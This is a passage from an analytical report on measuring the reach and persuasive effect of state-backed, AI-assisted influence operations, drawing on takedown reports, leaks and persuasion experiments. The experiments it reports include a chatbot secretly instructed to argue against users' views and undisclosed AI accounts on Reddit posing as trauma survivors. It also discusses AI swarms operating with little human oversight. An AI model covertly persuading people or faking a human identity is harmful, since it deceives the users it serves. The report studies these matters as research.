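The total also doesn't show how unevenly the response was spread across networks. One network with technical links to Iran had 16 accounts and 3.5% of the tweets, but received about 1.36 million likes, or 55 per tweet. A network linked to China posted ten times as much and averaged about two likes per tweet. In the Iran-linked network, a persona called Alicia Smith had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each.

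Her username included "FBR", for "Follow-Back Resistance", a custom among Trump's opponents of following anyone like-minded who follows them. Followers gained this way may follow thousands of accounts and see little of what any one of them posts. Still, one of her most popular tweets, a joke that Stephen King's best horror story was Trump's America, got 24,981 likes. Unless somebody bought the likes, many people did see her tweets. The account attracted these people by repeating what they already thought, and we can't tell from the likes whether it ever got them to look at something Iran wanted them to see.

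### The Breakout Scale

Because audiences are hard to count, many investigators instead record where the content spread. In *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020), Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, proposed a way to grade this spread. It relies on evidence that other researchers can check as soon as a post appears, and Brookings says it lets analysts compare operations without measuring changes in behaviour.

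| Category | Where the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media, beyond social platforms |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

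OpenAI grades the operations it exposes on this scale. None of the first five, exposed in May 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Nimmo said at the time, in remarks that LAist published, that a model can write the content but can't put it in front of people in a believable way. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that OpenAI placed the 2026 data-centre campaign in Category One.

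The International Burke Institute did slightly better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes its website, which claimed to belong to a community of experts in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site also listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. An article on migration carried the name and photo of an Australian food scientist.

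The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Typical posts got few views and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three because it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching genuine audiences.

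### What put Dark Clark in Category Five

In October 2026 OpenAI gave a much higher grade to "Dark Clark", the Russian operation behind the research centre in Latin America whose staff didn't know who they worked for. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had described a campaign it considered high-impact.

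According to Johnson, the grade reflects fact-checks and official denials that the operation's fakes seem to have provoked. In March the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording of a supposed state water company employee saying the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

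This is good evidence that the story had spread beyond the operation's accounts, but it doesn't show how many people heard the recording. A government worried about panic might deny a rumour about the capital's water when only a few hundred people have shared it, and the denial might reach far more people than the fake recording did.

Denials are also hard to place on the scale. Category Five is for content that prominent people amplify, and an official who denies a story does spread it, though unwillingly. But a denial is also a kind of government response, so someone could equally argue for Category Six. The grade also applies to the whole operation, although only a few of its fakes may have reached that level. The research centre's own studies could have had almost no readers.

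OpenAI rated as Category Four an Iranian operation that it exposed on the same day and named "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operation placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure is the outlet's potential audience, not the articles' readership. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

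A grade covers everything an operation does, including the work people do by hand, so the rise in grades between 2024 and late 2026 doesn't by itself show that AI made operations far more effective. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with models making some of the work easier.

### What a category doesn't measure

A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, and its most popular TikTok video had 63,300. OpenAI put the campaign in Category Two because it saw no sign that the videos had spread further. The Burke Institute is in Category Three, though its typical posts got few views. If the Stop News views were genuine, that campaign may well have reached more people than the Burke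 Institute did.

The categories are also ordinal, meaning they rank operations without fixed distances between the steps. Category Four is not twice Category Two, so an average grade for a year's operations has no clear meaning. Even the ranking fails at the top, because a post that calls for violence puts an operation in Category Six by definition, whether or not anyone reads it.

A grade can also change when investigators learn more. OpenAI originally placed Stop News in Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. OpenAI lowered the grade after VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators seem to have used technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. Grades that are too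 low are harder to notice, because a story can spread in private WhatsApp groups or on local radio without any investigator hearing about it.

### Operations that cultivate a few people

Some operators don't want a large audience. In April 2025, Anthropic reported an influence-for-hire service that used Claude and promoted clients' political messages through fake personas. It said the Breakout Scale's focus on viral moments didn't suit operations built around "relationship building and community integration", and it expected such operations to become more common.

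For example, a persona might spend a year in an online group for 300 local planning officials, earn their trust by giving helpful answers, and then recommend a client's proposal. The operation would stay in Category One unless an official visibly acted on the advice, even though it reached exactly the people the client wanted.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, responds to Anthropic's criticism with a broader framework. It adds three things that the Breakout Scale leaves out: individual conversations between people and AI, how well an operation has established itself in a community, and information inside the models. The last could matter if an operator got its claims into a model's training data, because the model might then repeat them to people who had never seen the operation's posts.

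The paper tests its framework on cases where the Breakout Scale works badly. This is a sensible way to show a gap in the scale, but it favours the replacement. A harder test would have two teams grade the same operations separately to see whether they agreed. The Breakout Scale uses public evidence that anyone can recheck, but trust within a community mostly shows up in private messages and long exchanges, which few outsiders can see.

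One of the six networks from 2022 had five accounts. Its main persona, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive campaign group and had apparent links to Iran. The account had 2,244 followers, and its most successful tweet had 612 engagements. Yet DiResta and colleagues found that several politicians and groups had thanked it for its support, including John Fetterman, then a candidate for the US Senate. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas posted its endorsement on Facebook, genuine organisations listed it as a partner and showed its logo, and NBC's local station in Washington quoted one of its tweets. On Reddit, an account that seems to have belonged to the same persona appeared to moderate a political forum.

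Most of the politicians' replies were routine courtesies. But the quotation on NBC would put this network in Category Four, and the Texan candidate's post might justify Category Five. The scale can therefore register this kind of success once it becomes public, but it gives the network the same grade as an operation with millions of viewers.

### Counting a share of the conversation

Investigators can sometimes measure how much of a public conversation an operation has taken over. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) did this for Storm-1516, the Russian operation known for its fake videos, by following 11 false stories from July 2023 to December 2024 that claimed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries.

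The stories were unusually easy to track. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy together with "Bugatti" or "Cartier" before, and it is difficult to discuss the stories without those words. The researchers calculated the share of X posts about the couple that contained a story's keywords, then compared each week with the month before the story appeared:

rise in a given week = average over the 11 stories of (share in that week − average share in the previous four weeks)

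| Time since the story appeared | Rise in share of X posts | Rise in share of Google searches |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 7.6 points | 5.3 points |
| Second week | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Third week | 1.6 points (could be chance) | 0.8 points |

The shares had been close to zero before. X users posted about the couple roughly 75,000 times a day, so 7.6% of an average week's posts would be about 40,000. This method needs only the number of matching posts, which a commercial monitoring service can supply, so it is practical even though X now restricts access to the posts themselves, as Warren explains in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

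Some of those posts could have come from the operation itself, or from people mocking the story. Warren and colleagues checked for both. Removing the fifth of users with the fewest followers, who are more likely to be bots, didn't weaken the result. They also used a language model to classify a sample of 40,000 posts. Allegations of corruption rose from about 10% of posts to 17% in the first week, while fact-checks made up only 0.3% of posts over the whole period. The model missed about 42% of the allegations that human coders found, so their true share was probably higher. If it missed them at a steady rate, the relative increase is still about right.

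The Google searches are the best evidence that real people saw the stories, because an operator trying to trend on X has little reason to fake searches. But neither share is a count of people. A few thousand very active users could write 40,000 posts, and millions could read them. The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed that week. If the operators released stories when Zelenskyy's spending was already becoming news, some of the rise in corruption allegations would have happened anyway.

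Warren and colleagues suggest that the whole campaign, which published about one false story a week, could have accounted for 7% to 10% of the conversation on its chosen topics. That estimate is more speculative because it assumes that the campaign's other stories did as well as these 11. A story about a president's new Bugatti may be more entertaining, and so more widely shared, than most propaganda.

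Storm-1516 got this attention largely by paying influencers with large followings to spread its stories. VIGINUM examined 77 of the stories and found that these influencers did most of the spreading. It found no widespread use of bot networks.

### What operators tell their clients

Operators have better records than outsiders, but they also have a strong reason to exaggerate. In September 2024, journalists obtained internal documents of the Social Design Agency, the Russian firm behind Doppelganger, a campaign that copied real news websites. According to Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), the Süddeutsche Zeitung received the files as hacked material weeks after the US Justice Department released its own evidence about the campaign.

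The leak included a video in the style of a film trailer. According to Laine and Morozova (2024), it shows the project's head, Ilya Gambashidze, sitting down at a computer while the screen displays "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". These claims about the operation's size don't show that anyone read what it published.

The agency's targets were no better as a measure of reach. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, by pdjukes, describes one document that defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD polling at 20%, and another that set the same target for the National Rally in France. A party's support depends on prices, immigration, its rivals and much else. If the AfD reached 20% for those reasons, the agency could still report success.

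VSquare reports that a later leak shows staff of the Russian presidential administration overseeing the agency's work, and that the files include reports on completed missions. Such reports are useful evidence of what the agency planned and did, as the data-centre team's work reports were for OpenAI. They are less reliable evidence of how well it worked, because the agency had reason to impress the officials overseeing it.

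Pamment and Tsurtsumia, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position. Investigators who call a weak campaign dangerous may therefore help its operators sell it to their client.

Figures that a third party generated are more believable, even when they appear in an operator's files. The leak contained 480 screenshots from the tool Meta gives advertisers to track their campaigns. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined them with more than 8,000 advertisements researchers had already detected. It estimated that the agency's advertisements had received over 123,000 clicks in the European Union since the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, and had earned Meta at least $338,000.

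That is roughly 15 clicks per advertisement. Even if every click came from a different person, the total would be about 0.03% of the EU's population. Many more people must have seen the advertisements without clicking, so the click count is a poor estimate of total reach. It better reflects how many people followed a link, although the agency may have saved screenshots of its more successful advertisements and some clicks may have been accidental.

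### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

None of these measures shows whether AI increased an operation's reach. A before-and-after comparison requires knowing when the operation adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a rare case where that date is known, the fake American news site DCWeekly, which belonged to the same Russian campaign as the luxury stories.

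Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. From then on, its articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere that day, but their wording appeared nowhere else online. One of the first included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes left in by mistake revealed instructions to favour Republicans or to take a cynical tone about NATO, and showed that a model was scoring articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

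The researchers had downloaded nearly everything on the site before its exposure, including 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier period. They used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the effect. A regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump at the date of the switch, also found a significant increase, but this result is less convincing because the method depends heavily on the weeks just before that date, when the site was unusually quiet.

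Wack and colleagues also conclude that AI broadened the site's coverage. They used software to estimate how each article divided among 28 topics, then calculated its entropy, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₈ ln p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article on the first topic, and so on. The average rose 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, though the paper describes this as almost twice as high. With only two topics, this would be like going from a split of 92% and 8% to one of about 83% and 17%.

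This measures how much each article mixes topics, not how many topics the site covers. A newspaper with a thousand articles, each entirely about a different subject, would score zero. The site did shift towards crime and guns, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. But it switched its sources to Fox News and a range of Russian state media at the same time. AI probably made the switch possible by translating the Russian articles and giving the American ones the desired slant, but some of the shift in topics could reflect what Fox News covers.

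Because the study covers only one site, it also can't rule out the effects of other changes in September 2023, such as new staff or a larger budget, as the researchers acknowledge. A comparison with a similar site that kept copying by hand would help. Even so, the study provides much better evidence of AI's effect on output than a report that an operation "used AI", because the date of the change is known and the record of what the site published is nearly complete.

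It has no equivalent record of who read the articles. Most of them were probably there to make DCWeekly look like a real newspaper, so that readers would believe the false stories planted among them. One false story, that Zelenskyy had bought yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media posts, including some by members of Congress. It might have spread as widely if the site had still been copying articles instead of using AI. Researchers could use the keyword method to compare false stories from before and after the switch to AI, but the 11 luxury stories began no earlier than July 2023, which leaves less than three months of stories from before the switch.

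## Persuasion: from experiments with chatbots to effects on a population

Even a complete list of the people who read a false story would not show whether it changed their minds. The persuasive effect depends on a comparison with what they would have thought or done without it:

persuasive effect = average outcome with exposure − average outcome for the same people without exposure

Nobody can observe the last term, the counterfactual, because the same person can't both see a post and not see it. Researchers have to estimate it from other people. The most reliable way is to choose at random who sees the post, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance.

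Comparing people who saw a campaign with people who didn't can be very misleading. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 voters who see posts from Russian accounts already supported Donald Trump, compared with 450 of 1,000 voters who don't see them. Support will be 45 percentage points higher in the first group even if the posts change nobody's mind. The comparison can also hide an effect. If a campaign targets voters whose support for its candidate is falling and slows the decline, their support may still fall faster than everyone else's.

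### What studies of Russian accounts could detect

No researcher could ethically have shown Russian propaganda to randomly chosen voters during an election, so the field evidence from 2016 is observational. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. The polling firm YouGov asked these users about issues and candidates in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted.

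About 15 people, 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% of the sample accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these accounts' posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations, though nobody knows which of these posts people read.

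Eady and colleagues compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones, which removes any difference between people that stays constant. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 outcomes concerning issues and ideology, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, so it allows comparisons between surveys that use different scales.)

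That limit is not very strict. A field experiment on targeted issue advertising, cited by Eady and colleagues, found an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the limit. Eady and colleagues' study therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it could not have detected one of the size that political advertising usually has. Because so few people accounted for most of the exposures, the study also provides little evidence about how the same posts would have affected a different audience.

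For votes, the best estimate was that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. This estimate applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a 0.78-point gain among them would be about 0.16 points across the electorate. Even if all those votes came from Hillary Clinton, so that each one added to Trump's total and reduced hers, the margin would change by only about 0.33 points. Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states Clinton needed, by 0.77 points.

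Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied people who had interacted with the Russian accounts, for example by liking a post or following someone who mentioned one of the accounts. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Interaction had no significant effect on any of six measures, including feelings about the opposing party.

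The main analysis could have detected only a large effect, because it compared 44 people who had interacted with the accounts with 1,106 who hadn't. For a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest difference that researchers would find four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106) = 0.43 standard deviations

A second analysis covered a longer period and included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts, which lowers the figure to about 0.2. But it relied on a single question about ideology. The main analysis also left out everyone who had interacted with the accounts before the first survey, and Twitter had already suspended many of the accounts by then.

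Bail and colleagues found that the people most likely to interact with the trolls were already interested in politics and followed mostly their own side. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* notes that this selection confounds estimates of the campaign's impact. It instead relates election odds to Russian holidays, when the trolls posted less for reasons unrelated to American opinion. This gets around the selection problem, but election odds reflect what people expect to happen, not whether any voter was persuaded.

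None of the comparisons between exposed and unexposed people would detect an effect that reached both groups. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. People who heard about the campaign on the news could have lost trust in the election without seeing any Russian posts.

### What one conversation can do

Experiments on AI persuasion solve the selection problem by assigning people at random. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025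 version of GPT-4o, moved 11.8 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Several of the findings bear on influence operations:

- A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The messages alone still moved people by about seven points.
- Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
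- Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can run, went from about six points to nine when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. That second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's own service, so an operator who copied the method exactly would still depend on an AI company.
- More persuasive models were often less accurate. When GPT-4o was using facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But instructing a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

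Two smaller studies are closer to what most operations do, which is post text. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 participants in total and found that AI-written messages shifted opinions even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues on tailoring but not on conversation. The results on conversation may still be compatible, because a smaller study could easily miss a difference of three points.

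Elections are a harder test of persuasion than policies, since most people already have a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, describes experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, in which participants exchanged a few rounds of messages with a chatbot. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even just before the 2024 American election. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

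Lin and colleagues found larger effects than those usually reported for political advertising. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested chatbots and real campaign advertisements in the same survey and found no evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive. Their advertisements were about policies, not candidates, so the two findings don't directly conflict. In an earlier experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect on views about immigration.

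Two papers from 2026 extend these results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. It also notes reports that covert influence operations now hold two-way text conversations with the public. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* finds sizable effects on both attitudes and behaviour, which it tested with petitions.

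### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All of these experiments bring people and persuasive material together. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening. They built a general-purpose assistant, recruited registered voters from three American states and had them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks:

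- The stealth group used an assistant with instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group used an unmodified assistant.
- The third group also used an unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is weak at persuasion. Velez and colleagues say the Claude Sonnet family tends to be the most persuasive, citing *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models from four leading companies.

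Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would change the result by 21 points. The stealth instructions would change it by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so the share would probably have been lower in ordinary use.

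But missing the message explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who did get it:

| Group and timing | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Stealth, people who got the message, with an opening for it in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Stealth, everyone who got the message during the eight weeks | 0.068 |
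| Stealth, everyone in the group | 0.034 |

The first step down probably reflects a weaker message. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. The second step could reflect the effect fading over time, and the third comes from people who never got the message. Each step cuts the effect by half or a little more. This breakdown is rough because people who discussed the economy the day before the survey may differ from everyone else.

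Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect with repetition. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but were no more persuaded.

Some users did notice, and the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An AI company could lose customers as a result, but a covert operator would be hurt less, because a user who distrusts one fake account may later encounter another.

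Velez and colleagues tested a company steering its own chatbot, not fake accounts posting on a platform. A short remark that arrives while someone is doing something else resembles a post in a feed, but a feed also shows how many other people seem to agree, and the experiment had no equivalent.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

For about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes or significantly challenges someone's view, that person can award its writer a "delta". The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

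Neither the forum's users nor its moderators knew about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes criticism of the lack of informed consent. The accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

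404 Media reported that a draft paper claimed the accounts "substantially surpassed human performance". The university has said it will not publish the results, according to its article *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, so outsiders can't properly check that claim.

The deltas would be hard to interpret even if the university published everything. Someone who awarded a delta to an AI comment might have been persuaded by a person making the same argument an hour later, so the deltas don't show what would have happened without the AI. Many human commenters put in little effort, and a higher success rate for the AI would show that it wrote better replies than the average commenter, but not how far opinion had moved. Part of its success may also have come from invented experiences, which a human could use too.

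The forum's users are also unusual because they ask strangers to change their minds, which most people who come across a political post haven't done. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI accounts can take part in a debate unnoticed and write replies that people find convincing, but it can't be used to estimate a persuasion rate for other platforms.

### From a paid survey to a platform

Survey experiments differ from social platforms in at least six ways, and most of the differences make the surveys overestimate persuasion.

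| In the survey | Likely error in the estimate | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers pay people to attend | Too high | Velez and colleagues: 40% of the stealth group never got the message |
| People have a long conversation | Too high for posts | Hackenburg and colleagues: a 200-word message had about 70% of a chat's effect |
| People know they are talking to AI | Slightly too low, if anything | Chen and colleagues: no clear difference when the AI posed as a person |
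| People hear one side | Too high | None in these experiments |
| People answer questions instead of voting | Probably too high | *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*: petitions, not votes |
| People answer immediately | Too high | Hackenburg and colleagues: 36% to 42% of the effect left after a month |

Survey participants may also be easier to persuade than other people. Velez and colleagues tested their platform's two models on users of Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. One conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation among the voters in the field experiment. The difference may also arise because the voters had already answered a question about basic income every week, which may have made their opinions firmer. If Prolific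 users are easier to persuade, the estimates from Hackenburg and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues could be too high, because both groups also recruited there.

The measurement for long conversations also overstates how persuasive posts are, because a participant who reads 200 words as a survey requirement pays far more attention than someone scrolling past a two-line reply.

Disclosure raises at least two questions, the first of which is whether people know they are talking to a machine. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human had the same measured persuasive effect as one that said it was AI. The margin of error was a little under a fifth of the chatbot's total effect, so a modest advantage is still possible.

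Participants in experiments may also know what the speaker wants. Those in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that a chatbot is less convincing when people think it is politically biased. An influence operation avoids this problem while it remains undetected, so the surveys may underestimate its persuasiveness in this respect.

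Hackenburg, Chen, Velez and their colleagues each had the AI argue only one side to a given participant. On a platform, people argue back and opponents run their own campaigns. Some of Lin and colleagues' chatbots argued for Trump and others for Kamala Harris, and both kinds persuaded people. If the same voters had talked to both, the effects would presumably have partly cancelled out. How much they would cancel out matters a great deal for any estimate of AI's effect on an election, but we can't determine it from these experiments.

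The petition results show that AI can change more than survey answers. But signing a petition online takes little effort. For an argument to change a vote, the voter has to remember it weeks later and still give it more weight than everything else they know about the candidates. Eady and colleagues asked people how they had voted but couldn't assign exposure at random.

Estimates of how quickly persuasion fades vary. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect on an index of three questions remained after five weeks. On one of those questions, about college tuition, an initial gain in support of about 13 points had shrunk to about 5, less than 40% of the original effect. If 40% of an effect survives each month, only about 6% will be left after three months. The effect may instead level off, but a single follow-up survey can't show which happens. An operation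 that wants to influence an election could avoid much of the decay by saving its effort for the last week.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues combined the effect of a conversation with the cost of getting someone to have one:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation / share of people still persuaded weeks later

They assumed that a conversation would produce one lasting supporter for every 20 people who took part, an effect of 5 percentage points. They tried three ways of recruiting people:

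| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The AI cost about five cents per conversation. If it had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen by only $1, because nearly all the money was spent on getting people's attention. Cheaper models would therefore do little to reduce the cost of this kind of campaign.

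For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading someone with an unskippable YouTube video. At $50 per 1,000 views, each view costs five cents. In the survey, the video also had a lasting effect of about 5 points. But people outside a survey pay less attention, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its effect, or 0.05 points. Five cents divided by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

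The chatbot, however, kept 100% of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that they may have overstated the chatbot's effectiveness. The 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, who guessed how much of the video's effect would carry over. The median was 14% and the highest was 60%.

We can change one assumption at a time to see how much each matters. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 102 of them (1.2%) said something to the chatbot. The report doesn't need the equivalent figure for the other advertisement, because halving take-up doubles the advertising cost per conversation.

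| Change | Chat, no payment | Chat, $1 offer | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $74 | $53 | $100 |
| Half as many people agree to chat | $146 | $72 | $100 |
| A tenth as many agree | $727 | $223 | $100 |
| Chat keeps 14% of its survey effect | $526 | $377 | $100 |
| Video keeps 14% of its survey effect | $74 | $53 | $7 |

The chatbot's cost depends heavily on take-up, especially without the payment, when almost all of it goes to advertising. With the $1 offer, take-up could fall from 1.2% to about 0.35% before the chatbot became more expensive than the $100 video.

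But the comparison with video depends even more on how much of the video's survey effect survives. If 14% survives, as the median expert estimated, video costs $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs seven to ten times as much with take-up unchanged. To match video's cost, the advertisement with no payment would need about 12 times as many people to accept the invitation. The advertisement with the $1 offer could not match it at any take-up rate, because the gift cards alone cost $1.65 per conversation.

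Applying the same 14% to the chatbot may be too harsh, because someone who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But many of the conversations were very short. Only 73 of the 102 people who took up the $1 offer sent the chatbot a second message, and counting only those people raises the cost from $53 to $73.

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy of cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Persuading that person to vote for a different candidate would probably cost more.

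How many people such a campaign can persuade depends mostly on how many agree to chat. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. If a tenth as many people agreed to chat, it would produce about 5,700, however much money the campaign had left. A campaign that recruited only through Prolific would be limited to about 5,500 votes, because Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

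A covert operator doesn't have to buy advertisements or pay people to talk. Its accounts can reply to strangers or send them private messages, so its cost per conversation could be far below $2.39. That cost depends on how many people answer, how long they keep talking and how quickly the platform removes the accounts. Chen and colleagues measured none of these with their advertisements, and the Reddit experiment took place in a forum where people had asked for replies.

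## Forecasts: what evidence a prediction of AI persuasion at scale should rest on

In the most alarming forecasts, a single operator's AI accounts can talk to millions of strangers at almost no cost. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) call such accounts a malicious AI swarm, which they define as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. It is unclear whether IntelEye's agents would qualify, since leaving comments from bought accounts requires neither memory nor adaptation.

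In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on a workshop held in October 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, bring in more operators and make campaigns harder to discover, because operators would no longer need to reuse the same text.

The argument for large effects has five premises:

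1. AI makes content and accounts cheap.
2. The accounts escape detection.
3. Real people see what they post.
4. Seeing it changes what people believe or do.
5. Opponents and platforms don't cancel the effect.

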